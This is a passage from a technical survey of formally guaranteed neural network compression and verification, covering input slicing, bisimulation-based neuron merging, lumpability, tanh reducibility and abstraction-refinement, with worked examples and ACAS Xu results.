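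*Efficient Formal Safety Analysis of Neural Networks* (2018) uses the same slope for verification. It presents Neurify, a verifier that encloses an undecided ReLU between two parallel lines, which in this example are 0.75s and 0.75s + 0.75. Lahav and Katz's line runs halfway between them. Neurify needs both lines because it proves properties of the original network, whereas Lahav and Katz need only one because they are building a new network that may differ from the original by a bounded amount.

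A straight line also has a smaller worst-case error than the bias shift that Plate and colleagues use. Their replacement for max(0, x − 0.95) on [0, 1] is off by almost 0.05 at x = 1, whereas the best straight line is off by at most 0.02375. A constant of 0.025 would do almost as well, with an error of at most 0.025, and it can be folded into the next layer's biases without extra connections.

### How the errors add up

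Lahav and Katz prove that a neuron's output is off by at most e₁ + e₂ if errors from earlier removals change its sum by at most e₁ and replacing the neuron adds an error of at most e₂. This holds because neither a ReLU nor the replacement line has a slope greater than 1, so neither enlarges an error in its input.

However, the weights between layers can enlarge errors. Suppose the neuron with the error of 0.375 feeds two neurons in the next layer, with weights 2 and −3. Their sums can be off by up to 0.75 and 1.125. If the output multiplies these neurons by 4 and 5, the bound on its error is 4 × 0.75 + 5 × 1.125 = 8.625, which is 23 times the original error.

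The true error in this example can't exceed 5.625. Both errors come from the same neuron and push the output in opposite directions, so they never add together. The bound is larger because the calculation keeps only a range of errors for each neuron, not the source of those errors.

On the ACAS Xu networks, the bounds grew very quickly:

| Threshold for relaxed redundancy | Neurons removed in total | Bound on output error |
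|---|---|---|
| None (stable neurons only) | 4.2% | 0 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 4.2% | 0.02 |
| 10⁻³ | 4.6% | 2.64 |
| 10⁻² | 4.9% | 525.1 |

The loosest threshold allows the removal of only about 100 neurons beyond the stable ones across all 45 networks, or roughly two per network. Each tenfold increase in the threshold multiplies the bound by more than 100, partly because more neurons contribute errors. *Efficient Formal Safety Analysis of Neural Networks* describes the final error as exponential in the error introduced at each neuron, and therefore recommends tightening the bounds on early neurons.

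Lahav and Katz say that their output bounds are far from tight. This is partly because the formula for a replaced neuron in their appendix applies the whole line, including the intercept, to the incoming error, when only the slope should apply. The bound remains valid, but it counts the neuron's own error twice. Correcting this would at most halve the totals, so the double counting can't explain a figure like 525.1.

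As with any ε-equivalence, the label is guaranteed to stay the same only where the top class leads by more than twice the bound. With the ACAS Xu bounds, the required lead would be 0.04 at the tightest threshold, 5.28 at the middle one and more than 1,050 at the loosest. *Exact and Asymptotically Complete Robust Verifications of Neural Networks via Ising Solvers* (2026) uses the same margin to transfer robustness proofs from a pruned network to its original. If the pruned network's correct class leads by more than the margin throughout a neighbourhood of an input, the original classifies the whole neighbourhood correctly. If the correct class trails by at least the margin somewhere in the neighbourhood, the original is not robust there. If neither condition holds, the original may or may not be robust.

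### Neurons that are redundant only one at a time

Two neurons can each be redundant without being redundant together. Suppose class A leads class B by 1.0 on some input, and two neurons each contribute 0.6 to A's score. Removing either one alone leaves A ahead by 0.4, but removing both puts B ahead by 0.2 and changes the label.

Exact redundancy can fail in the same way. If a later part of the network takes the maximum of two non-negative neurons whose values are always equal, you can replace either with 0 without changing the result, but not both. Stable neurons don't have this problem, because replacing one leaves its value unchanged, so every other neuron receives the same inputs as before.

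Lahav and Katz deal with this in three steps:

1. Use the verifier to find every neuron that is result-preserving redundant on its own.
2. Remove these neurons one after another, as long as simulated inputs reveal no change of label.
3. Run a single verification query on the network with the whole chosen set removed.

The simulations only identify candidates for removal, and the guarantee comes entirely from the last query. Lahav and Katz tried the procedure on small parts of the ACAS Xu input domain, and it succeeded in 75% of them. When it fails, a smaller set of candidates might still pass. Finding the largest removable set is difficult, and they leave better search strategies to future work.

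### Slicing the input domain

A neuron that switches within the full domain may still be stable on part of it, as in the small network for |x|. That network's output is x on [0, 1] and −x on [−1, 0], so two linear formulas and a check of the input's sign can replace it on [−1, 1].

Lahav and Katz apply this idea, which they call input slicing, to a larger network. They divide the input domain into sub-domains, make a copy of the network for each, and simplify each copy for its sub-domain. To process an input, the system finds the sub-domain that contains it and runs only that sub-domain's network.

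Halving the range of each of an ACAS Xu network's five inputs three times gives eight intervals per input and 8⁵ = 32,768 sub-domains. On average, MILP bounds alone proved 67.3% of the neurons stable in each sub-domain, compared with the 4.2% that the full procedure found stable over the undivided domain.

They ran the remaining steps on a random sample of 50 sub-domains. The search for stable neurons went as follows:

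| Outcome | Average share of all neurons |
|---|---|
| Proved stable by MILP bounds, with 10 seconds per query | 68.5% |
| Shown to switch by 100,000 simulated inputs | 26.4% |
| Proved stable by the Marabou verifier, with 4 hours per query | 1.7% |
| Not proved stable | 3.4% |

Almost all the proofs came from the step with the 10-second limit. Of all the neurons, 70.2% were stable. About a fifth of these were stably active, so a method that looked only for inactive neurons would have missed them. Removing sets of result-preserving neurons added 12.3 percentage points, for a total of 82.5%, which left an average of about 52 of the 300 hidden neurons in each small network. Another 7.2% of neurons were still candidates for removal when the verifier ran out of time.

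The 82.5% figure combines removals that carry different guarantees. Removing the stable neurons keeps all five scores exactly the same, but removing the others preserves only the advisory, so a user who needs the scores can rely only on the 70.2% figure.

Lahav and Katz also give a headline reduction of up to 71%. This figure must measure something different from the 82.5% average, since a maximum can't be lower than an average of the same quantity. It may refer to the reduction for stable neurons, which is close at 70.2%.

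The contribution of the result-preserving neurons is less certain than the rest. Lahav and Katz report that joint removal eliminated an additional 24.6% of neurons in the sub-domains where it succeeded. If that is a share of all neurons, success in 75% of sub-domains should have raised the average by about 18 points, not 12.3. The number of sub-domains in the breakdown is also unclear, because it is 10 in the chart's caption but 50 in the text. The MILP result doesn't depend on this sample, because it covers all 32,768 sub-domains.

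### Slicing until the network is linear

In some sub-domains, Lahav and Katz removed every hidden neuron, so the network there became a single linear formula. In another, they could remove only 58%. They suggest that if the sub-domains were small enough, all neurons would be stable in every one of them, which they call complete linearisation.

This works for most sub-domains but not all. The neuron max(0, x₁ − x₂), with both inputs between 0 and 1, switches along the diagonal x₁ = x₂. If we cut each input range into 8 intervals, the diagonal passes through 8 of the 64 squares, and the neuron is unstable in each of them. With 16 intervals, it passes through 16 of 256. The unstable share falls from one eighth to one sixteenth, but no grid of this kind eliminates it.

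Relaxed redundancy can handle these remaining squares. On the 8-interval grid, the neuron's sum ranges from −1/8 to 1/8 in a square on the diagonal, so the best straight-line approximation of its output is off by at most 1/32. Halving the interval width halves this error. This gives a piecewise-linear approximation of the network with a proven error bound in each sub-domain. Lahav and Katz found very low errors in most of their sub-domains.

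An exact version has to cut along the lines where neurons switch, rather than parallel to the axes. In *Regional, Lattice and Logical Representations of Neural Networks*, Preto and Finger (2025) rewrite a ReLU network as a list of regions, each with its own linear formula. In one example, with two inputs between 0 and 1, the output is x₁ − x₂ + 1 throughout the region where the first hidden neuron is off and the second is on. They see such lists as a possible path to interpretability, but a list can be exponentially longer than the network. Their basic algorithm considers every combination of active and inactive neurons. To save time, they discard combinations no input can produce, and each neuron they find to be stable halves the number of combinations left to check in its layer.

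*Traversing the Local Polytopes of ReLU Neural Networks* (2021) avoids many impossible combinations by starting in one region and moving to its neighbours, changing the state of one neuron at a time. On a digit classifier with only 60 hidden neurons, the search still sometimes crossed more than 10,000 regions before it found a misclassified image, even though no pixel could change by more than 0.05.

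Very small regions around individual inputs are much easier. Panchuk (2024), in *Formal Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, simplified a network that detects botnet activity from 50 features of network traffic. It had 72 hidden ReLUs. Panchuk took 836 traffic records that the network had classified correctly but with little confidence, and allowed nine timing features to vary by a fixed percentage while the others stayed constant. For each record, a solver then checked which ReLUs could switch:

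| Allowed variation | ReLUs left on average | Records with a proven label | Time for all records |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.23 | 763 | 6 min 32 s |
| 10% | 0.48 | 722 | 15 min 8 s |
| 15% | 0.83 | 711 | 92 min 22 s |

Most of these simplified networks were completely or nearly linear. But each one is valid only around a single record, and together they cover very little of the input domain. The running time also rose fourteenfold as the variation tripled. Panchuk expects the method to become less effective on larger regions and notes that it could eventually take longer than analysing the original network.

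### What slicing costs

Slicing makes each evaluation faster but uses much more memory. If every sub-domain kept about 52 hidden neurons, as the sampled ones did, the 32,768 small networks would contain about 1.7 million hidden neurons in total, compared with 300 in the original network. Slicing all 45 ACAS Xu networks this way would produce almost 1.5 million small networks.

Even after complete linearisation, the formulas would take more memory than the original network. A linear formula from five inputs to five outputs has 30 numbers, so 32,768 of them need about 980,000 numbers, compared with about 13,300 for the original network. At four bytes per number, the formulas for all 45 networks would take roughly 177 megabytes, while the networks themselves take less than three. The ACAS Xu networks were meant to replace a large lookup table, and complete linearisation turns them back into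 a table, with a formula in each cell. However, evaluating a formula takes 25 multiplications instead of about 13,000.

Producing the small networks also takes a lot of computation. In the sample, about 5% of neurons, or 15 per sub-domain, still needed a stability query after the MILP bounds and simulations. Over all 32,768 sub-domains, that would be about 500,000 queries, each with a four-hour limit, not counting the search for result-preserving neurons. The queries can run in parallel, but Lahav and Katz completed the full procedure only on their sample.

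The most serious limit is that the number of sub-domains grows exponentially with the number of inputs. Dividing each input's range into eight intervals gives 8ⁿ sub-domains for n inputs. For an image with 784 pixels, cutting each pixel's range once would give 2⁷⁸⁴ sub-domains, or about 10²³⁶. Lahav and Katz say in their slides that they don't expect the method to work well on image recognition networks.

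They suggest slicing at a hidden layer instead. The original network would run up to that layer, and the values there would determine which simplified network completes the computation. They did not test this. The layer would have to be narrow, since even halving the range of each of 50 neurons gives about 10¹⁵ combinations. *PREMAP* (2024), which approximates the set of inputs that lead to a given output, involves a similar choice of where to split. In its experiments, splitting the inputs worked well for problems with few inputs, while problems with many required splitting on the states of individual ReLUs.

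If the goal is only to verify a property, the small networks don't need to be stored. *Harnessing Neuron Stability to Improve DNN Verification* (2024) describes a verifier that detects which neurons are stable in the part of the problem it is currently examining. It uses that stability only for the current step and leaves the original network unchanged. The potential gain is large because fixing the state of one ReLU halves the number of cases to check in the worst case, as *Clip-and-Verify* (2025) explains. With 67.3% of 300 neurons stable, about 98 can still switch, so a typical sub-domain has at most 2⁹⁸ patterns instead of 2³⁰⁰. If all 32,768 sub-domains were like this, they would have at most 2¹¹³ patterns in total.

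## Merging neurons that provably compute the same value

Slicing removes neurons mainly by making them stable, but merging also works on unstable ones. If two neurons in the same layer always have equal values, you can delete one and add its outgoing weights to the other's, even if both switch between active and inactive. Prabhakar's test for such duplicates uses only the network's weights and biases. It needs no verifier or input domain, and its guarantee covers every possible input.

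### Grouping neurons by total incoming weight

Prabhakar adapts bisimulation from the theory of computing processes, where two states of a system are bisimilar if they behave alike at every step. In a network, a bisimulation divides each layer into groups. Neurons in the same group must have the same activation function, bias, and total incoming weight from each group in the previous layer, though the individual weights may differ.

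Prabhakar's example has two inputs and two hidden layers of three ReLU neurons each, with all biases at 0. The first-layer neurons are a₁, a₂ and a₃, and the second-layer neurons are b₁, b₂ and b₃. The groups are {a₁, a₂} and {b₁, b₂}, and every other neuron is in a group by itself. b₁ receives weights of 1 and 3 from a₁ and a₂, while b₂ receives 2 and 2, so both totals are 4. Because a₃ is its own group, b₁ and b₂ must also receive the same weight from it.

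We can show that b₁ and b₂ are always equal by working forward from the inputs. Each input is its own group, so a₁ and a₂ must have identical weights from each input and therefore always have the same value, v. Together they contribute v + 3v = 4v to b₁ and 2v + 2v = 4v to b₂. Everything else that b₁ and b₂ receive is the same, so they are equal. The same argument applies to each later layer through to the output.

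Equal totals would not prove that b₁ and b₂ compute the same value if a₁ and a₂ could differ. For example, if a₁ were 1 and a₂ were 2, they would contribute 7 to b₁ and 6 to b₂.

In the merged network, one neuron replaces a₁ and a₂, another replaces b₁ and b₂, and the weight between them is 4. The new second-layer neuron's outgoing weight is the sum of the outgoing weights of b₁ and b₂. The merged network has four hidden neurons instead of six and is exactly equivalent to the original. The proof doesn't depend on any property specific to ReLU, so it works for any activation function.

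### Finding the coarsest grouping

Prabhakar's minimisation algorithm starts with groups that are as large as possible and splits them only when it has to:

1. In each layer, group all neurons that have the same activation function and bias.
2. Look for a group whose members receive different total weights from some group in the previous layer.
3. Split it into smaller groups whose members receive equal totals.
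4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until every group passes.

The algorithm never separates two neurons that share a group in some bisimulation, because neurons that receive equal totals from each of several small groups also receive equal totals from any combination of those groups. The result is therefore the coarsest bisimulation, which has the fewest groups.

An implementation needs to give each input its own group, because Prabhakar's pseudocode starts with all the inputs in one group and no later step splits it. Followed literally, the pseudocode would merge two neurons with input weights (1, 3) and (2, 2), which generally compute the same value only when the two inputs are equal.

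The running time is O(n̂(m + n log n)), where n is the number of neurons, m is the number of connections and n̂ is the number of neurons in the minimised network. Checking all the totals takes about m steps, and sorting the members of a group takes up to n log n. Every split adds at least one group, so the algorithm runs for at most n̂ rounds. For an ACAS Xu network, with 310 neurons and 13,000 connections, the formula gives about 5 million basic steps, which a computer can do in well under a second. By comparison, the time limit in NNSimplify was four hours for a query about one neuron.

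The result is the smallest network that any bisimulation can produce, but it may not be the smallest equivalent network, which is NP-hard to find.

### Redundancy that the weights don't reveal

Take a network with one input and four hidden ReLU neurons that computes

max(0, x) − max(0, −x) − max(0, x + 1) + max(0, −x − 1).

The first two terms always add up to x and the last two to −(x + 1), so the output is −1 for every x. Setting the output bias to −1 would make all four neurons unnecessary. But no two of them have the same incoming weight and bias, so bisimulation merges none of them. A verifier could find this redundancy by checking whether the output can ever differ from −1.

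Bisimulation also ignores the input domain, so it can't remove a neuron that is off for every valid image but would switch on for an invalid pixel value such as 5. The method is fast because it doesn't compute which inputs activate which neurons, but for the same reason it misses much of the redundancy. Prabhakar calls the method "syntactic" and leaves notions based on the neurons' behaviour to future work.

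Exact duplicates are also rare, because training adjusts each weight separately in tiny steps and seldom gives two neurons identical weights. Prabhakar expects few networks to shrink much under exact bisimulation, but reports no experiments that measure this.

### Allowing a small difference

Prabhakar therefore defines an approximate version, δ-bisimulation, in which the biases and total weights within a group may differ by up to δ. The merged neuron takes its weights from one member of the group, so the result depends on which member you choose.

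Suppose two ReLU neurons have incoming weights of 0.8 and 1.0, and the output adds their values. For an input x between 0 and 1, the output is 1.8x. The two neurons' values differ by at most 0.2, so they can merge when δ = 0.2. The output then becomes 1.6x or 2x, depending on which neuron is kept, and the error is at most 0.2.

There may no longer be one best grouping. If a third neuron has a weight of 1.2, the middle neuron can merge with either neighbour, but all three can't merge because 0.8 and 1.2 are too far apart.

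To bound the output error, let eᵢ be the largest difference in layer i between a merged neuron's value and the value of any neuron it replaces. The inputs are unchanged, so e₀ = 0. Two things add to the error in each layer:

- The weights can multiply the error from the previous layer by up to a. For ReLU networks, a is the number of neurons in the widest layer times the largest absolute weight.
- The mismatches within groups add up to b, which is δ(pV + 1), where p is the largest number of groups in a layer and V is a bound on the neurons' values.

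Prabhakar also doubles the error from the previous layer, because two neurons that are each within eᵢ of the merged value may be 2eᵢ apart. This gives

eᵢ = 2a·eᵢ₋₁ + b.

So e₁ = b, e₂ = 2ab + b and e₃ = (2a)²b + 2ab + b. After k layers, the sum is

eₖ = b(1 + 2a + … + (2a)ᵏ⁻¹) = ((2a)ᵏ − 1)b / (2a − 1).

Prabhakar's paper has (2/a)ᵏ instead of (2a)ᵏ. This must be a misprint, since it would make the bound negative whenever a is greater than 2. *Syntactic vs Semantic Linear Abstraction and Refinement of Neural Networks* (Chau, Křetínský and Mohr, 2023) also treats it as a typo.

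The corrected bound is valid but very loose. In the example with weights 0.8 and 1.0, a is 2, b is 0.56 and k is 2, so the bound is 2.8, or 14 times the true maximum error of 0.2. The bound gets much looser with depth. For a network with layers of 50 neurons and weights of up to 1, a is 50. With k = 6, (2a)ᵏ is 10¹², and the bound is about 10¹⁰ times b. To guarantee an output error below 0.01, b would have to be about 10⁻¹², and δ is always smaller than b. Single-precision weights have only about seven significant digits, so this tolerance allows hardly any merges beyond the exact ones.

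The doubling may be unnecessary, because Prabhakar's proof for a single layer never uses the distance between two members of a group. Without the doubling, the bound in this example would be about 32 times smaller, but still far too large to be useful.

Comparing the original and merged networks directly, as in a two-copy query, avoids adding up worst cases neuron by neuron. *Approximate Bisimulation Relations for Neural Networks* (2022) takes this approach. Its method differs from δ-bisimulation despite the shared name, and it checks a smaller network but does not identify which neurons to merge.

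### How much approximate merging removes

Chau and colleagues wrote the first implementation of Prabhakar's method. Their definition of a match is stricter because it compares incoming weights one by one instead of by group total. Under this definition, a neuron with weights 1 and 3 matches one with weights 2 and 2 only if δ is at least 1.

On MNIST networks of various sizes, merging took one to two seconds. In networks with 400 or more neurons, it could remove up to 55% of them without a significant loss of accuracy, though this was measured on test images rather than proven.

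Chau and colleagues compared this with two methods based on neurons' values on sample images. DeepAbstract, an earlier tool, groups neurons with similar values and keeps one from each group. Their own tool, LiNNA, replaces a neuron with a weighted combination of several others, chosen to match its values on the sample as closely as possible. LiNNA could remove 80% of the neurons in the larger networks without a significant loss of accuracy, and its faster version took two to three seconds.

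Sampling did better than comparing weights because it accounts for which inputs the network is likely to receive, but it gives up the guarantee for all inputs. Chau and colleagues prove an error bound for LiNNA that covers only inputs on which each replacement stays within a known distance of the original neuron. On test images, some neurons' errors were larger than any on the training images, although most were much smaller.

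### Merging neurons in proportion

The neurons with weights 0.8 and 1.0 can merge with no error. For any positive number r, max(0, rz) = r·max(0, z), so the first neuron's value is always 0.8 times the second's. Keeping the second neuron and raising its outgoing weight from 1 to 1.8 gives exactly the original output.

In *Compressing neural networks via formal methods*, Ressi, Romanello and colleagues (2024) develop this into a more general merging rule. They start from lumpability, a method for combining equivalent states of a Markov chain, which is a model of a system that moves randomly between states. Prabhakar's bisimulation is the same as an existing form of lumpability, called exact lumpability. Ressi and colleagues extend bisimulation to neurons whose biases and total incoming weights are proportional, with a positive ratio. The extension works for ReLU and a variant called leaky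 ReLU, but not for smooth activation functions such as tanh.

Their definition contains an error that matters when you merge several layers at once. It compares the total weight from each group, as bisimulation does, but the members of a group may now have different values. Suppose a₁ = max(0, x) and a₂ = max(0, 2x), so that a₂ is always twice a₁. Let b₁ receive weights 1 and 3 from them, and b₂ receive 2 and 2. Both totals are 4, so the definition counts b₁ and b₂ as duplicates, but at x = 1, b₁ is 7 and b₂ is 6. The method is safe if you merge one layer, update the weights, and then test the next layer of the reduced network.

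Ressi and colleagues also consider neurons whose weights are a combination of several others' weights. Merging such a neuron is exact only if the others' sums have the same sign. With sums of 1 and −1, for example, a neuron that adds them outputs max(0, 1 − 1) = 0, but the two ReLU values add up to 1. Serra and colleagues avoid this problem in LEO by folding only neurons that are stably active.

Ressi and colleagues merged neurons in one 128-neuron layer of each of three networks, two trained on MNIST and one on house prices. They created the redundancy themselves after training. They left as many of the layer's neurons unchanged as the previous layer had, usually 16 or 32, and replaced the other neurons' weights with combinations of the kept neurons' weights. They then retrained the rest of the network.

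| Weights in the merged layer | Result |
|---|---|
| All positive, exact combinations | Up to 112 of 128 neurons removed with no loss of performance |
| All positive, with small random errors added | Gradual loss, smaller when each combination used more neurons |
| Positive and negative, exact combinations | Sharp loss as more neurons were removed |

One of the MNIST networks was an autoencoder, which compresses an image and then reconstructs it. Removing 112 neurons cut it from 205,856 parameters to 116,144, a reduction of 44%.

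These figures show that the merging step works, but they don't measure how much redundancy ordinary training produces. Ressi and colleagues note that a layer with only positive weights can't provide the nonlinearity a network needs to learn. Its neurons are effectively stably active, so LEO's rule for folding such neurons already explains the exact result. The method failed in the mixed-sign case, which is closer to an ordinary network. Ressi and colleagues leave the study of weights in real networks to future work.

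### When comparing weights finds everything

For some networks, simple comparisons of weights are enough to find the smallest equivalent network. The classic case is a network with one hidden layer of neurons that use tanh, a smooth S-shaped function that rises from −1 to 1. *Functional Equivalence and Path Connectivity of Reducible Hyperbolic Tangent Networks* (Farrugia-Roberts, 2023) builds on Sussmann's 1992 theorem that such a network has a smaller equivalent if and only if it meets at least one of four conditions.

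| Condition | How to remove a neuron |
|---|---|
| A neuron's outgoing weight is 0 | Delete it |
| A neuron's incoming weight is 0 | Delete it and add its constant contribution to the output bias |
| Two neurons have the same incoming weight and bias | Merge them and add their outgoing weights |
| Two neurons have opposite incoming weights and biases | Merge them and subtract one outgoing weight from the other |

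The last rule works because tanh(−z) = −tanh(z). For example, in 3 tanh(x + 1) + 2 tanh(−x − 1) + 4 tanh(0.5), the first two terms combine into tanh(x + 1) and the third is a constant of about 1.85, so one neuron plus this constant can replace all three neurons.

A network that meets none of the conditions is irreducible. Any other network of the same size that computes the same function can differ from it only in the order of its neurons and in sign changes to weights and biases that cancel out. Farrugia-Roberts uses this in an algorithm that tests whether two networks are equivalent. It removes the redundant neurons from both, puts the signs and order of the remaining neurons into a standard form, and checks whether the results match.

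Reducible networks have many more weight settings that give the same function. If two identical neurons have outgoing weights of 3 and 2, any other pair that adds up to 5 gives the same function, including 1,000 and −995. Someone who inspected only one of these weights could easily overestimate how much the neuron matters. Farrugia-Roberts proves that any two equivalent weight settings of a reducible network are connected by a path that keeps the function unchanged. If at least half the neurons are unnecessary, there is such a path with at most seven straight segments.

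ReLU neurons have a different symmetry, in which doubling a neuron's incoming weights and bias and halving its outgoing weights leaves the network's function unchanged. Phuong and Lampert found in 2020 that the function of some ReLU networks determines their weights, up to this kind of rescaling and the order of the neurons. But comparing neurons in pairs doesn't find all the redundancy in ReLU networks. For example, it misses the four neurons that together always produce −1.

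*Singular Learning and Occam's Razor in Deep Monomial Networks* (Kohn, Marchetti and colleagues, 2026) studies networks of any depth whose neurons raise the weighted sum of their inputs to a fixed power r. If r is large enough, the network's function determines its weights, up to reordering and rescaling, exactly when no neuron is inactive or has incoming weights proportional to another's. This fails for r = 2. For example, (x + y)² + (x − y)² − 2x² equals 2y², so one neuron can replace three even though no two of the three have proportional incoming weights.

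Their main theorem concerns critical points, which are weight settings where small changes can alter the function in fewer independent ways than usual. For large r, these are exactly the settings with a removable neuron. Kohn and colleagues suggest that this helps explain why training tends to produce simple functions. However, they don't analyse training, and their theorem requires an enormous power r, above 10²¹ for a network with the layer sizes of ACAS Xu.

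### Nearly redundant networks

Exactly reducible networks make up a vanishingly small share of all possible weight settings. Training doesn't choose weights at random and may favour simpler solutions, but in practice a network is more likely to be close to a reducible one than exactly reducible. *Proximity to Losslessly Compressible Parameters* (Farrugia-Roberts, 2023) examines how many neurons such a network would need if each weight and bias could first change by up to ε.

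Farrugia-Roberts gives an O(h log h)-time algorithm that finds the smallest network exactly equivalent to a given one-hidden-layer tanh network with h neurons. It sorts the neurons to place duplicates next to each other. If small changes are allowed, deciding whether a given number of neurons is enough becomes NP-complete, even with one input and one output.

Choosing which neurons to merge together is the hard part. With one input, each neuron is a point whose coordinates are its incoming weight and bias. A group of neurons can merge if their points fit into a square with sides of 2ε, so choosing the groups is similar to covering all the points with as few of these squares as possible.

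Farrugia-Roberts also gives a faster method that may overestimate the number of neurons needed. It takes the neurons one at a time and adds each to an existing group if it is within ε of the group's first member. The number of groups can depend on the order. Suppose three neurons have equal biases and incoming weights of 0.8, 1.0 and 1.2, with ε = 0.2. Starting from 0.8 gives two groups, because 1.2 is too far from 0.8, but starting from 1.0 puts all three in one group.

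## Merging neurons with a one-sided guarantee, and undoing merges when a proof fails

The error bounds for merging similar neurons are usually too loose to use. But many safety properties only require that an output not exceed a limit. For these, it is enough to have a one-sided bound, which guarantees that the smaller network's output is never below the original's.

*An Abstraction-Based Framework for Neural Network Verification* (Elboher, Gottschlich and Katz, 2019) turned this idea into a verification method. The method merges neurons that may behave quite differently, producing a much smaller abstract network. If that network is too coarse to prove the property, the method undoes some merges and tries again.

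### Splitting neurons so that every change has one direction

Merging two neurons changes their values, so the method must identify which changes can only raise the output. Often neither raising nor lowering a neuron's value guarantees this. Suppose a hidden neuron h feeds g₁ with weight 2 and g₂ with weight 5, and the output is g₁ − g₂. Raising h raises the output through g₁ but lowers it through g₂.

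Elboher and colleagues therefore rewrite the network first, without changing what it computes:

1. Split each hidden neuron into two copies with the same incoming weights. One copy keeps the positive outgoing weights and the other keeps the negative ones.
2. Working backwards from the output, split each copy again. One part feeds only neurons whose increase raises the output, and the other feeds only neurons whose increase lowers it.

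Every hidden neuron now affects the output in a single direction. A neuron is "inc" if raising its value raises the output, and "dec" if lowering its value raises the output. In the example, h becomes an inc copy that feeds g₁ and a dec copy that feeds g₂. Both copies always have the same value as h, so the output does not change.

The method may replace a neuron with up to four copies, so an ACAS Xu network can grow from 300 hidden neurons to 1,200. The copies are exact duplicates, and Prabhakar's bisimulation would merge them again, but this method needs them because it will merge each copy with different neurons.

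### Merging in the safe direction

Two neurons can merge if they are in the same layer and the same class. For two inc neurons, the merged neuron takes the larger of the two incoming weights on each connection and the sum of the two outgoing weights. Its value is at least as high as either original's, so the merge cannot lower the output. For two dec neurons, the merged neuron takes the smaller incoming weights instead.

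Elboher and colleagues illustrate this with three inc neurons that receive two values, x₁ and x₂:

- v₁ = ReLU(x₁ − 2x₂)
- v₂ = ReLU(4x₁ − x₂)
- v₃ = ReLU(2x₁ − 3x₂)

The outgoing weights of v₁ and v₂ add up to 8, and the outgoing weight of v₃ is 4. Merging v₁ and v₂ keeps the larger weight from each input, which is 4 for x₁ and −1 for x₂. Merging v₃ into the result leaves these weights unchanged and raises the outgoing weight to 12.

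| Hidden neurons | Output | Value at x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5·ReLU(x₁ − 2x₂) + 3·ReLU(4x₁ − x₂) + 4·ReLU(2x₁ − 3x₂) | 25 |
| 2 | 8·ReLU(4x₁ − x₂) + 4·ReLU(2x₁ − 3x₂) | 40 |
| 1 | 12·ReLU(4x₁ − x₂) | 48 |

The rule works only if the incoming values are at least 0, which is always true of values from an earlier ReLU layer. The network's own inputs may be negative, and then a larger weight gives a smaller sum. For an input of −1, neurons with weights −1 and −2 output 1 and 2, but the merged neuron has the larger weight, −1, and outputs only 1. If both outgoing weights are 1, merging lowers the total from 3 to 2. The paper's lemma is stated for "every x", without this condition. An implementation can meet the condition by measuring each input from the lowest value in its domain, adjusting the first layer's biases to match, and taking the larger or smaller bias when it merges neurons.

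### Verify, check, split, repeat

The full method is a form of counterexample-guided abstraction refinement, a standard technique for verifying ordinary programs. It runs as follows:

1. Merge neurons to create an abstract network.
2. Ask a verifier whether the abstract network's output can exceed the limit. If the answer is UNSAT, the property holds for the original too, and the search ends.
3. If the answer is SAT, run the original network on the input that the verifier found. If the original also exceeds the limit, the property is false, and the search ends.
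4. Otherwise, the counterexample is spurious. Split a neuron off from its group and return to step 2.

Suppose x₁ and x₂ range from 0 to 1, and we want to prove that the three-neuron network's output never exceeds 35. The one-neuron network reaches 48 at x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0, but the three-neuron network gives 25 there, so the counterexample is spurious.

To choose which neuron to split off, Elboher and colleagues look for the merge that distorted the network most on this input. For each original neuron and each incoming connection, they multiply the change in weight by the change in the neuron's value. For v₁, the weight from x₁ and the neuron's value both rose from 1 to 4, which gives 3 × 3 = 9. The highest scores for v₂ and v₃ are 0 and 4, so v₁ is split off. The new abstract network computes 5·ReLU(x₁ − 2x₂) + 7·ReLU(4x₁ − x₂), which never exceeds 33 on this domain. This bound proves the property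 with two hidden neurons instead of three.

The scoring rule is only a heuristic. Splitting off v₂ would have produced a network whose output never exceeds 30, a tighter bound with the same number of neurons. But v₂ scored 0 because the merged neuron had taken v₂'s weights. A proof is still valid after a poor choice, though it may take more rounds.

The loop always ends if every call to the verifier does. All merging happens in step 1, and each later round adds at least one neuron, so after finitely many rounds no merges are left. The abstract network then computes the same function as the original, and no counterexample can be spurious. In that worst case, the verifier spends time on all the smaller networks and then still has to analyse the expanded network, which may have four times as many neurons as the original.

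### Results on ACAS Xu

Elboher and colleagues tried two ways to create the first abstract network. The cautious way repeatedly merges the pair of neurons with the most similar incoming weights until the property fails on one of a set of sample inputs. In the example, it would start with v₁ and v₃, whose weights differ by at most 1. The other way, merging to saturation, continues until each layer has at most one neuron of each class, which leaves at most four neurons per hidden layer, or 24 in an ACAS Xu network.

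They expected the cautious start to be faster because it should need fewer refinements, but merging to saturation was faster on almost every query. They suggest that very coarse networks are so quick to verify that the extra rounds add little time. In the runs that finished, the last abstract network averaged 268.8 neurons, including inputs and outputs. That is only 13% smaller than the original network's 310, but less than a quarter of the expanded network's size.

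They then compared merging to saturation with the Marabou verifier on its own, using two kinds of query with a limit of 20 hours each:

| | 90 queries about two properties | 900 robustness queries |
|---|---|---|
| Solved with abstraction | 58 | 805 |
| Solved by Marabou alone | 35 | 893 |
| Median time with abstraction, where both succeeded | 1,045 s | 0.026 s |
| Median time for Marabou alone, where both succeeded | 63,671 s | 15.07 s |
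| Average size of the final abstract network | 385 | 104.4 |

On the first set, the method solved more queries and was about 60 times faster, even though its final networks were larger on average than the original. Neuron count is therefore a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. Elboher and colleagues presume these networks were easier to verify because many of the original neurons were still merged.

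The robustness queries tested whether a small change to an input could make the second-best advisory overtake the best. Abstraction was usually much faster but failed on 88 more queries than Marabou alone. These queries were relatively easy, since Elboher and colleagues picked inputs on which the best advisory was far ahead. A small abstract network can be enough to prove a property that holds by a wide margin, but a narrow margin may require undoing most of the merges.

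### Freezing neurons as well as merging them

Liu, Xing and colleagues (2022), in *Abstraction and Refinement*, reduce the fourfold expansion to at most a doubling by keeping the split between inc and dec neurons but dropping the split by sign. Suppose a neuron has outgoing weights of 2 and −3 to inc neurons and 5 to a dec neuron. The earlier scheme needs three copies of it, one for each weight. The later scheme needs two, one with the weight 2 and the other with −3 and 5, because raising the neuron's value lowers the output through both of those connections.

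They add a second way to remove a neuron, called Freeze. It replaces an inc neuron with the highest value it can take on the input domain, and a dec neuron with the lowest. The neuron is then a constant, which the next layer's biases can absorb. If the neuron is stably inactive, its highest value is 0, so freezing it is the same as the exact deletion in NNSimplify. For other neurons, freezing adds error, but sometimes less than merging. On one input in the paper's example, the original output is 5. Merging two neurons raises it to 15, whereas freezing one of them raises it only to 7.

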